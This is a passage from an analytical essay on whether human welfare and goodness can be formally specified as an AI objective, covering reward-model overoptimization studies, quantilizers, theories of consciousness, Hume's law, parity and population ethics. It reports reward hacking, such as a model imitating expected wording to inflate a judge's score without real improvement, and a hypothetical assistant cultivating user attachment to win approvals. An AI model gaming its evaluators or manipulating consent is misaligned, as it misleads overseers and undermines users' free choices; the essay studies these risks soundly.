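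*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability more practically. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving is hackable only if optimising it leaves people worse off than that behaviour would. The survey meets this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how to correct a proxy so that, under the assumptions of its theorem, optimising it never does worse than the ordinary behaviour. This guarantee is much weaker than unhackability, but it would rule out the disasters in the table of cases as long as the ordinary behaviour is free of them.

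### Measuring the rise and fall

The theorems do not establish when a real proxy will start to mislead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this in 2022 with language models from the GPT-3 series. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then selected or trained for answers that scored well on a small model and checked those answers with the gold model.

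The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. In one method, *best-of-n*, the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score R followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1.2 and β is 0.2, for example, R peaks at 1.8 when d is 3, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 22,000 answers. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, d(α − β log d). The researchers proposed the first formula after trying values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000, so it was more than a curve fitted after the fact.

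Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores. The small models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured more precisely how much extra data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the peak were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%, and doubling the peak reached with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

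The reason, according to their theory, is that more comparisons help a system choose the best answer from a larger pool, but when quality follows a bell curve, the best of a million answers is not much better than the best of a thousand. The pattern held for different proxy sizes and for noisy labels, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The study used a model in place of people, and it selected or reweighted existing answers without training a system to write new ones. Both are important gaps when applying the result to human welfare.

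Yang and colleagues later found the same rise and fall with rubrics. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline in methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Retraining reward models on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain.

The survey also calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more careful, stating that true quality may keep improving, fall immediately, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover, depending on conditions. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds. A proxy that scores every answer exactly 5 points too high, for instance, still picks the best one. In a case the paper describes, a revised prompt raised a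 model's score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80% because the model imitated the expected wording, but the model was no more precise at finding the defects it was supposed to identify.

### Searching less hard

When people game a measure, its designers can make it harder to predict. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, discusses keeping a measure secret, varying it at random, combining several measures, and choosing it after the event. Medicare, for example, could decide which survey questions count only after patients have answered, so hospitals would have less reason to concentrate on one of them. Manheim warns that secrecy can make a measure seem unfair and undermine trust. He also suggests that designers imagine, before adopting a measure, how people would game it. None of these methods adds a good that the measure omits, such as freedom.

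Another approach is to limit how hard a system searches. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set out conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing any fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Simple or even random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. They argue that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

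Aouad and colleagues say that the KL divergence engineers allow, which limits how far they search, should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-n, ten times as much data therefore justifies choosing from at most about ten times as many answers.

A *quantilizer*, which Taylor described in 2016, limits the search more directly. It starts from a range of ordinary behaviour, such as the plans that competent care-home managers might make, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks a plan at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how often a manager would make each one. Skalse and colleagues list quantilizers among the alternatives to maximising a reward.

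Suppose one of 1,000 plans scores highest but does 1,000 units of harm, and the others do none. A manager who picks from all the plans at random causes an average of 1 unit of harm. A maximiser chooses the harmful plan every time and causes 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks at random from the 100 top-scoring plans, so it causes an average of 10.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Keeping only the top fraction q of plans makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm that cannot be negative, the expected amount is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. This holds however wrong the proxy is and however heavy the tail of its errors. A limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee, because it allows a rare action to become vastly more likely as long as it stays rare.

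The table shows what a designer gains by choosing a smaller q when welfare and error follow the same bell curve, as in the first example of selection on error.

| Fraction q | Average welfare of the chosen plan | Largest possible multiple of ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 1,000 |

Moving from 10% to 1% raises average welfare by about half but increases the possible harm tenfold, so a designer who is unsure about the proxy has good reason to stop early.

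The bound's value depends on the ordinary behaviour it starts from. If managers already neglect residents, a quantilizer may multiply the neglect by up to 1/q, and it cannot find a solution that no manager would think of. The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. A system that picks from the top 10% at each step can make a particular pair of actions up to 100 times as likely, and a particular sequence of six up to a million times as likely. To keep the original bound, the designer would have to apply the limit once to whole plans, which requires knowing how likely people are to carry out each one.

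## Whether conscious experience can be formally specified

A quantilizer limits the damage from a bad objective, but it doesn't help anyone write a good one. According to one argument, nobody can write one, because welfare depends on something that no formula captures. The argument has three steps:

1. How well a person's life goes depends at least partly on how her experiences feel to her.
2. A machine can compute a score only from physical or computational facts, such as which neurons are firing or which program is running.
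3. Those facts don't settle what anyone feels.

If all three claims are true, a machine could take identical readings from two people and give them the same score even though one was delighted and the other felt nothing. Few people deny the first claim, that feelings matter to some extent, and the second is true of any machine, so the dispute is about the third.

### Mary and the zombies

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about colour and the brain from black-and-white books and screens. When she goes outside and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave out *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience. Similarly, a doctor born unable to feel pain could master the neurology of migraine and still not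 know what her patients feel.

Philosophers use two other thought experiments against *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and makes people wince, complain and keep their weight off a bad leg. In *inverted qualia*, two people both call tomatoes red and stop at red lights, but one of them sees tomatoes the way the other sees grass. In *absent qualia*, something works exactly as a mind does but feels nothing. Ned Block imagined the people of China communicating by radio, each doing the job of one brain cell, and doubted that the country as a whole would feel anything. *A Role for Qualia* sets out the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true: the mental is functional, qualia are mental, and qualia are not functional.

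David Chalmers argues that neuroscience can explain how the brain tells colours apart or controls speech, but that these explanations leave open why any of that activity comes with experience. He calls this the *hard problem*. He asks people to imagine a *zombie*, a being physically identical to a person but with no experience. If the idea contains no contradiction, he argues, the physical facts don't logically guarantee experience.

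### What Mary can do without leaving the room

At most, these arguments show that nobody could deduce a feeling from the physical facts by logic alone. To measure welfare, a machine needs only that the same physical facts come with the same feelings in the actual world. Chalmers thinks they do, and he doesn't believe that zombies exist. In his view, laws of nature link experience to physical organisation, and scientists would have to discover these laws, as they had to measure the strength of gravity. A machine could apply such a law even if nobody could have deduced it by logic.

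Many physicalists go further and hold that a feeling is a physical state. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, which nobody could have worked out from the meaning of the word "water". Mary may likewise have known the facts about red all along and then come to know one of them in a new way. Saul Kripke objected that something can look and taste like water without being water, whereas anything that feels like pain is pain, so it is harder to explain why pain and its brain state seem separable. This is a serious objection to the claim that they are identical, but it doesn't rule out a reliable law connecting them.

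David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied to Jackson that Mary gains abilities rather than information. She can now recognise red by sight, imagine it and remember it, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill that no book could teach. Critics answer that she also seems to learn a fact about other people, namely what they experience when they look at tomatoes.

In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary knows every physical fact about color vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. An objective function can do without whatever she gains when she first sees red, because it only has to sort cases correctly, not convey what they are like. From inside her room, Mary could work out which people were seeing red and learn from their reports which shades they enjoyed. Similarly, a doctor who has never felt pain could still decide which patient needs help first.

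In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named the task of determining which physical systems are conscious the "Pretty-Hard Problem". He doubts that any theory could explain why experience exists, since one can always imagine the same facts without it. But he knows of no philosophical reason why it should be impossible to determine which systems have it.

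Functionalists reject the argument's third claim. If pleasure is a functional role, as they hold, a detailed enough description of that role specifies it. Their case is stronger for pleasure than for colour. It is easy to imagine that someone else sees red the way we see green, but very hard to make sense of a man who feels agony whenever he eats chocolate and who, because of how it feels, relaxes, smiles and asks for more. The role can't consist only of seeking things out, since people can want things without liking them. Functionalism also implies that a computer with the right organisation would have feelings.

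### One set of voltages, several tunes

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that no program could produce feelings. He works at Google DeepMind but says the paper doesn't reflect the company's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

Lerchner starts from the standard account of physical computation, in which a mapping f takes physical states to abstract ones, so that when the system moves from state p to state p′, the computation moves from f(p) to f(p′). He argues that the mapping isn't in the machine, because a chip contains only voltages and somebody has to decide that a certain range counts as a 1. With different mappings, the same sequence of voltages could be a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of share prices. Whoever chooses the mapping must already have experiences and concepts, so Lerchner concludes that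 computation can't be the source of experience. He compares a program that simulates a brain to one that simulates photosynthesis without making any glucose.

Defenders of a mechanistic view of computation reply that the way a device's parts work determines what it computes, without anyone having to interpret it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) answers on Lerchner's behalf that someone still has to decide which physical systems count as the same kind of mechanism.

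Lerchner's argument is a good warning against assuming that a program is happy because it has a variable named "happiness", but it doesn't refute functionalism. People decide what counts as a key, yet any piece of brass or steel with the right shape will open the lock, whatever they call it. A functionalist can say that feelings likewise depend on the pattern of causes inside a system rather than on how anyone labels its voltages.

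Even if Lerchner is right, human welfare could still be computable. He holds that experience is wholly physical. He points out that saying "I am in pain" moves air, so if the pain helps cause the words, it must have physical effects. Jackson's original argument treated qualia as having no physical effects, which would mean that how red looked to Mary did not help cause her gasp at the tomato. He later abandoned the argument. Lerchner even allows that a machine with the right physical constitution could be conscious. He does not claim that there is anything magical about biological brains, although *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* objects to his paper on the grounds that there is not.

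A program that scores welfare also doesn't have to feel anything. The photosynthesis program makes no glucose, but it can calculate how much a leaf will make. Similarly, another program might use brain measurements to calculate how much pleasure a person feels. Lerchner's conclusion matters instead for deciding whether to give simulated people any score at all.

### Pleasure as symmetry

In *Principia Qualia*, a short book from 2016, Michael Edward Johnson proposed a law linking physical states to *valence*, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Johnson assumes that every experience has a corresponding mathematical object with the same structure. He calls this principle "Qualia Formalism" in the text that appears in Qualia Computing's *Principia Qualia* (2017). His *symmetry theory of valence* holds that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience.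 Johnson later co-founded the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), and QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* presents the idea as an exact law of nature for every conscious system.

A symmetry is a change that leaves an object as it was. A square has eight: four reflections and four rotations, counting the rotation by zero degrees. An oblong has four. Moving one corner of the oblong usually leaves only the rotation by zero degrees. Johnson treats the number of symmetries as the best measure, but in a later paper, quoted in QRI's *PrincipiaQualia*, he concedes that it may be impossible to calculate for the foreseeable future.

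Counting symmetries requires a rule for turning brain data into the right mathematical object, and nobody has found that rule yet. QRI acknowledges that the theory would be ill-defined if the choice of object were arbitrary. One rule might represent a moment of contentment as a square and another as a lopsided figure. With a suitable decoding method, a researcher could read the same contentment from either, but the square would have eight symmetries and the lopsided figure only one. Johnson has suggested that the choice may become trivial once scientists know what physical stuff experience consists of. Until then, nobody can use the theory to calculate how pleasant an experience is.

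The main argument for the theory is an analogy. Pleasantness seems to be a global, simple and important feature of an experience, as symmetry is of a mathematical object. But the object's number of dimensions is also global, simple and important, so the analogy does not single out symmetry. Johnson also notes that people enjoy music and abstract mathematics more than one would expect from evolution, which is suggestive but has many other possible explanations.

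He proposes some tests, such as checking whether data from more pleasant brain states are easier to compress, since symmetrical things contain repetition. A failed test wouldn't necessarily refute the theory, which concerns the symmetry of the mathematical object, because a defender could say that the brain data were a poor guide to that symmetry. In some epileptic seizures, for example, huge numbers of neurons fire in step while the patient is unconscious. *A review of Principia Qualia* argues that correlations between brain data and experience reveal little without a broader theory of consciousness.

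A system that maximised symmetry would push minds towards uniformity. Johnson might accept this, because he thinks extremely pleasant and unpleasant states both contain little information. However, a nearly featureless object might also describe a mind that feels nothing, and the designer would need a theory of consciousness to tell the difference.

### A grid that outscores a brain

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT), which offers a measure, Φ (phi), of how conscious a physical system is. Φ doesn't measure welfare, since it could be as high in agony as in joy. A designer could therefore use it only to decide which systems' welfare to count.

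Φ reflects how much the parts of a system affect one another. In Aaronson's simplified version, one splits the system into parts A and B, fixes B's present state, sets A's at random, and measures in bits how much B's next state varies. One then does the same in the other direction and adds the two figures. Φ is the total for the split where that total, adjusted for the size of the parts, is lowest. In a system of two switches that each keep their own setting, neither affects the other, so Φ is 0. If the switches instead swap settings at every step, each determines the other's next setting, and Φ is 2 bits.

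The definition is computable in principle, but the number of splits grows exponentially with the size of the system. A system of 300 switches can be split in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. Aaronson suspects that even a good approximation is infeasible to compute for large systems.

His main objection would stand even if Φ were easy to calculate. Using mathematics from the error-correcting codes in CD and DVD players, he described a system that multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed matrix. The matrix mixes the numbers so thoroughly that Φ equals half of all the information in the system, so Φ grows without limit as n increases. With n at about 10¹⁴, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain, even though the system does nothing that anyone would call intelligent.

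Tononi accepted the result and offered a simpler example. In a reply that Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi said that a flat square grid of XOR gates would also be conscious. (An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) The grid's Φ is roughly the square root of the number of gates, so if a brain had a Φ of a million, a grid of about a trillion gates would match it, and one of four trillion would have twice as much. The same gates arranged in a single line would have almost no Φ, however many there were.

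Tononi argues that a theory of consciousness should be judged by facts rather than common sense, since common sense once led people to believe that the sun went round the earth. One such fact is that people remain conscious after losing the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, but not after losing the cortex, which has 16 billion. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another.

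Aaronson replies that the cerebellum might have its own experience, which the rest of the brain can't access. Tononi assumes that it doesn't, and Aaronson thinks it equally reasonable to assume that a grid of gates feels nothing. He compares IIT to a thermometer that gives a lower reading for boiling water than for ice. Tononi is right that science can overturn common sense, but nobody has independent evidence about the grid like the evidence astronomers had about the sun.

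IIT may still be a good guide to which parts of a human brain support consciousness. But it would be a disastrous objective, because a system that maximised total Φ could cover the planet with grids and would not need people.

### No meter to check the meter against

Researchers can calibrate a measure of feeling against what people say they feel. Tononi and Koch (2015) point out that confidence falls with infants and patients with severe brain injuries, who can't talk about their experiences. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) describes the difficulty as the lack of an independent "consciousness-meter" for calibrating a theory's predictions.

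Two theories of consciousness can agree about everyone who can report their experiences and still disagree about other systems. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that a digital computer would "experience next to nothing" even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. A functionalist expects the simulation to feel what the brain would feel.

| System | Integrated information theory | Functionalism |
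|---|---|---|
| A person who is awake | Conscious | Conscious |
| A person in dreamless sleep | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| A digital simulation of a waking brain | Next to nothing | Conscious |
| A large grid of XOR gates | Conscious | Not conscious |

Asking the simulation wouldn't help, because a faithful simulation of a cheerful woman would produce the same words as her brain and so would describe itself as cheerful on either theory. Yudkowsky's two sets of pictures raised a similar problem, but the engineers in that case knew how to label a molecular smiley face, whereas nobody knows how to label the simulation.

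An argument by Chalmers might extend the calibration from people to machines. Suppose surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so that his behaviour never changes. Chalmers finds it implausible that the man's experience would fade while he went on sincerely describing vivid colours, and concludes that the experience would survive. Lerchner answers that the chips copy the pattern of firing but remove the metabolism that experience depends on. This explains why the experience might disappear, but not how a man with half his neurons replaced could be so wrong about what he sees. Performing the operation wouldn't settle the question, because the man would report no change whether or not his experience survived.

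A hospital comparing two painkillers doesn't need to choose between the rival theories of consciousness, because they agree about its patients. The choice matters for a system that maximises welfare for the resources it uses, since the highest-scoring option may be one the theories disagree about. Suppose the energy that supports one person at a welfare level of 8 could instead run 1,000 simulated people at the same level. The simulations' total welfare would be 8,000 if functionalism is right, but zero if they feel nothing.

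A system that maximised expected welfare would replace the person with the simulations even if it gave functionalism only a 1% chance of being right, because the simulations would still have an expected value of 80, ten times hers. By its own estimate, there would then be a 99% chance that nobody was left to feel anything.

### Writing, reading and checking

People can still write a welfare function despite the argument from experience. Tononi has written a function for consciousness, and someone could still guess a correct one for pleasure.

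The argument also doesn't rule out a machine that reads the function's inputs from physical data. It would do so only if feelings could vary in the actual world while every physical fact stayed the same, and neither Chalmers nor Lerchner believes that they do. Reading a brain in enough detail may still be an extremely difficult problem for engineers and neuroscientists.

Researchers can test a formula for pleasure on people by comparing its results with what they say they feel, though such reports have all the faults of surveys. They can't test it on an engineered mind that would say the same things whether or not it felt anything. A designer could respond by restricting the objective to human beings with ordinary brains, which would exclude the simulations and the grids. But someone would still have to decide how much an implant or a drug can change a person's brain before her score becomes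 unreliable.

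## Whether what is good can be formally specified

Even if engineers could restrict their objective to ordinary brains and measure perfectly what every person felt, chose and believed, they would still have to specify which outcomes are better than others. Philosophers have given several reasons to think that no formula can do this.

### No "ought" from an "is"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. He found it "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce an "ought" from facts alone.

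Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, explains the gap between "is" and "ought" as a point about logic. "Fritz is a bachelor" does not entail "Fritz has no wife" by its form alone, because an argument of the same form leads from the true "Obama is a Democrat" to the false "Obama has no trousers". The inference about Fritz needs the extra premise that bachelors have no wives. Similarly, facts about a patient's pain don't entail that a nurse ought to give him morphine without a premise about when nurses ought to relieve pain.

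Arthur Prior found exceptions to Hume's law, the claim that factual statements never entail an "ought". For example, "It is raining" entails "Either it is raining or Fritz ought to buy lunch". But the "ought" plays no role in this inference, which would be just as valid with any other claim about Fritz. Pigden restates Hume's law to exclude such cases, and Russell (2022) proves a precise version of it in *How to prove Hume's Law*. In her book *Barriers to entailment* (2023), she argues that the law is as secure as the rule that statements about the past never entail statements about the future.

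Past observations don't logically imply anything about the future, so weather forecasters assume that nature will continue to behave as it has. Under Hume's law, facts alone don't imply value judgements either, but a designer can assume something about what is good, such as Bentham's view that it is pleasure. Hume defined virtue as whatever wins a spectator's approval, which makes moral truths depend on facts about people. A designer can therefore write an objective function, but can't derive one from data without a value judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about data on people's choices. A forecaster can check her forecast by waiting to see whether it rains, but no observation will settle whether Bentham was right.

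### Is pleasure good?

The philosopher G. E. Moore argues that nobody can define "good" in other terms. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he considers the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". People can still sensibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire something, so he concludes that the two ideas differ. He applies the same reasoning to pleasure, since someone who wonders whether pleasure is good isn't wondering whether it is pleasant. This is known as the *open question argument*.

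The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* describes the objection that Moore's argument relies on a general puzzle about definitions. A definition that captures a concept perfectly should seem uninformative, so Moore's test may reject every informative definition. For example, a child who can recognise a circle may still wonder whether all its points are the same distance from the centre.

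Another reply accepts that "good" has no definition but holds that goodness might still be identical with a natural property, as water is with H₂O, even if the meaning of the word doesn't reveal it. On one version of this view, "good" refers to whatever property causes people to use the word as they do. If that is right, a machine could search for the property in data.

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged this version with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, which *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* describes as a revival of Moore's argument. In Muñoz's version, pleasure governs the use of "good" on Earth, while beauty governs its use on a twin planet. A visitor from Earth says that only pleasure is good, and her twin denies it. The theory seems to imply that they just mean different things by "good", but they appear to disagree. Janice Dowell replies that intuitions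 about what words mean in an imaginary language are not evidence.

The blog post *against synthetic ethical naturalism* (2006) criticizes the comparison between goodness and water. If another liquid filled the lakes of a distant planet and quenched thirst there, it still wouldn't be water. The post argues that it would be absurd to conclude, by analogy, that an act could play the whole role of a good act and still not be good because it had the wrong underlying property.

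An objective function only has to give better outcomes higher numbers, however, and that doesn't require a definition of "good". Moore allowed that what we desire to desire might always be good. If so, a machine could score outcomes by that standard without error, but its designer couldn't prove that the standard was right. Chemists established what water is by experiment, and nobody has a comparable experiment for goodness. A machine that searched for whatever governs the use of "good" would identify pleasure on one planet and beauty on the other, and its data wouldn't show which to maximise.

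### Rules and the cases they miss

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone writes a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Suppose a designer builds the objective function from many small moral rules, starting with "Keep your promises." A woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should still stop to help an injured child on the way. The designer can add an exception for emergencies, but then needs another for promises that matter more than a minor injury. On McDowell's view, the designer would never finish adding exceptions. He thought that a virtuous person recognises what matters in each case without deriving it from a code.

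Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, finds the same difficulty in ordinary shopping. A buyer may care about price, safety, beauty and sustainability, among other things. Even with a list of 24 criteria, she couldn't say exactly how elegant a lamp is, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. Heylighen adds that people are unaware of most of the values they rely on, so they can't write them down.

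Barnett's argument about GPT-4 suggests the reply that a machine can learn a function from examples without anyone listing rules. Heylighen partly agrees, because he thinks language models learn human values from what people write.

A trained network is a fixed set of numbers that a computer applies mechanically, so if one judged every case as a wise person would, a mechanical procedure could match virtue. McDowell could accept this, since his target was a code that someone could follow without already understanding what virtue requires, and nobody can use a network's numbers that way. His argument has more force when engineers want to check the network. Without a complete written standard, they have to rely on people's judgement of particular cases. They can check a sample of ordinary cases this way, but the experiments with language-model judges showed that a system in training can find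 the unusual cases where its judge is wrong.

### A small raise that settles nothing

Even a flawless judge might be unable to express its verdicts as single numbers. Suppose Maya can become a teacher or a cellist, and after long thought she finds neither life better. Someone then offers her the same teaching job with an extra £500 a year. The new offer is slightly better than the original teaching job, but she still doesn't find it better than being a cellist.

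No function U can represent all three judgements. If neither A nor B is better, their numbers must be equal:

U(A) = U(B)

Since A+ is better than A,

U(A+) > U(A) = U(B)

and A+ must be better than B, which Maya denies. The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes that options can be "on a par", meaning that people can compare them although neither is better and they aren't equal.

Some philosophers reply that "better" is vague, like "bald". Suppose the cello is worth 50, teaching could reasonably be worth anything from 40 to 60, and the raise adds 1. Every reasonable function ranks A+ above A, but only those that assign teaching more than 49 rank A+ above B. A set of functions can therefore represent Maya's judgements even though no single function can.

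Others reply that one life is better and Maya doesn't know which. If teaching is worth 50 and she thinks the other life is equally likely to have any value from 40 to 60, teaching has a 50% chance of being better. A £500 raise that adds one point to teaching increases this to 55%, which would explain why it hardly helps her decide. But a machine that maximised expected value would score teaching with the raise at 51 and the other life at 50, and choose teaching. Defenders of parity answer that someone who knew both lives intimately might still hesitate, and they doubt that this person would be missing any fact.

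The argument is a good reason not to trust a single number in close cases, but it doesn't show that using one does much harm. If neither life is better, a machine that chooses teaching for Maya hasn't given her a worse life. The harm is clearer when the machine makes the same choice for everyone. A national careers service that scored teaching at 51 and music at 50 would send everyone in Maya's position into teaching, and the country would run short of cellists. The service could avoid this by letting people decide for themselves whenever the reasonable functions rank the options differently.

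### Three steps to a crowded world

Conflicts between intuitions about population are harder to leave to individual choice. An argument that goes back to Parfit shows how these conflicts arise by comparing three possible worlds.

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 90 | 90,000 |
| Q | the same 1,000 people at 91, and 99,000 others at 1 | 190,000 |
| R | the same 100,000 people, all at 2 | 200,000 |

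Q seems better than P, because everyone in P is better off in Q and the additional people have lives worth living. R seems better than Q, because it has more welfare and shares it equally. Yet most people think P is better than R, because they reject the Repugnant Conclusion. These judgements form a cycle. An objective function ranks outcomes by assigning them numbers, which can't be ordered in a cycle, so it must contradict at least one of the judgements. Arrhenius's theorems derive conflicts of this kind from assumptions that are harder to reject.

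Eckersley considers letting the system remain uncertain about which ranking is right, but this doesn't remove the conflict. Each possible ranking contradicts at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of contradicting each judgement add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be a third or more. With n judgements that can't all be true, at least one of the probabilities must be 1/n or more.

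Vagueness may also break the circle. Eckersley mentions the philosopher John Broome's idea that there is no sharp level of welfare above which adding a person improves the world. If a life at level 1 falls in the vague zone, it may be unclear whether Q is better than P. But the system then has no clear instruction about whether to create the 99,000 people.

Aliman and Kester claim that the theorem doesn't apply to their proposal, which takes into account how people alive now feel about the path to an outcome. People in a small, happy population may find a huge, poor one repugnant. People already in the huge population may find shrinking to the small one repugnant, since that could involve genocide.

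Letting the ranking depend on who is alive avoids the contradiction, because the people of P can approve of moving to Q and reject moving to R, and the people of Q can approve of moving to R. But a system that consulted whoever was alive at each stage would go from P to Q and then to R, which the people of P rejected. The designer could prevent this by giving the people of P a permanent veto, but then 1,000 people would overrule the other 99,000 about their own welfare.

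A philosopher who ranks populations by hand must also give up one of the judgements to be consistent, so the problem is not specific to machines. The theorems show that people's intuitions conflict, rather than that a formula misses something people understand. A designer can write a function that violates one of these intuitions, though many people will object to the choice.

### The specification trap

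Each of these difficulties has a partial remedy, so a designer might hope to combine the remedies. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that the remedies interfere with one another. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025 and which Spizzirri revised the following April, rests on three claims:

- Facts about what people do can't establish what they ought to value.
- Values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued.
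- A capable AI system changes the world, so the concepts in its objective stop fitting the situations it meets.

To illustrate the third claim, Spizzirri imagines an assistant that must get users' consent before it does anything important. Engineers define consent as explicit approval. Over time users become attached to the assistant, partly because trusting users are easier to assist, and they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still gets their explicit approval, but they may no longer be giving it freely.

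Spizzirri argues that if people's values conflict and have no common scale, engineers who try to learn them by gathering more data about behaviour will only record the conflict. A system that keeps several objectives separate can discard any option that is worse than another on every objective, but it must still choose among the rest, and facts alone don't determine how. The objectives also change in meaning as the system changes the world.

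These problems make one another worse, but perhaps less than Spizzirri suggests. A designer can openly adopt a value judgement and ask people to decide close cases, without deriving values from data or putting them all on one scale. Spizzirri objects that assuming a framework only moves the gap between facts and values, and that asking people about every decision is impractical. But under Hume's law, people can't avoid such an assumption either, and a system needs to ask only when the options are close and the stakes are high. The consent example is also less novel than it looks. Courts have long set aside gifts from elderly people to carers who exploited their trust, and a definition of consent based on that experience would have covered the assistant, though designers can't count on finding a precedent for everything.

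The argument applies only to *closed* specifications, those that stop changing in response to whatever they govern. Spizzirri thinks closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, but expects them to fail for autonomous systems as those systems become more capable. Spizzirri says the paper doesn't prove that every closed specification must fail, and calls the prediction "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty".

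Spizzirri argues that periodically revising a fixed objective is not enough. Retraining a system every month only gives it "a fresher dead snapshot" of human values, because it still pursues a fixed target between updates. An *open* specification would keep changing through continuous interaction with people, in its concepts as well as its scores.

But two of the three difficulties affect an open system as much as a closed one. It must still act when values conflict, and it still can't derive what it ought to do from facts. Spizzirri concedes both points, so the case for openness rests on the third difficulty, that the world changes. Such change shows that objectives need revising, and perhaps the concepts in them too, but it doesn't show that frequent revision by people would fail. Spizzirri also sees force in the objection that "open specification" is a placeholder for a solution. Whoever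 monitored an open system would need standards of their own, and those could become fixed too.

### More answers than atoms

Heylighen makes a stronger claim. He argues that no physically possible computer could map and evaluate every outcome, so a complete utility function is impossible. If a language model writes a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are

10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

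possible answers. Even a chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe.

This is a sound argument against scoring every outcome in turn, but specifying a function doesn't require that. No computer could list the sums of all the roughly 10²⁰⁰ pairs of hundred-digit numbers, but a short program can add any pair it is given. Likewise, a program that scored answers for honesty would be complete if it could score any answer it was given. The number of possible answers makes it hard to find the best one, but a system can settle for the best of the few thousand it has time to consider.

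Heylighen's better argument is that the things people value interact, so nobody can score them separately. If every combination of 1,000 yes-or-no features needed its own score, the function would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰¹, and no rule could shorten it. But people judge unfamiliar situations with brains of limited size, so the standards they use can't be that irregular. The objection would succeed only if the correct standards were far more complicated than anything people can apply, and Heylighen's numbers are no evidence that they are.

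### Fixing a procedure instead

Designers can avoid writing down what is good by specifying a procedure for working it out. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act on these predicted wishes only where they agreed. For example, if a man asks for a sugary drink because he doesn't know he has diabetes, the machine would predict what he would ask for if he knew.

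The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a more formal version in 2012. Engineers would record enough data about a person's brain to pick out a mathematical model of it. They would then define an imaginary situation in which that person could think for as long as necessary, with the help of an enormously powerful computer, before writing a utility function. The machine would try to maximise the function the person would write. Nobody would have to run the whole calculation, because the machine could act on its best guess of the result, as a mathematician can make a well-founded guess about a number too large to compute.

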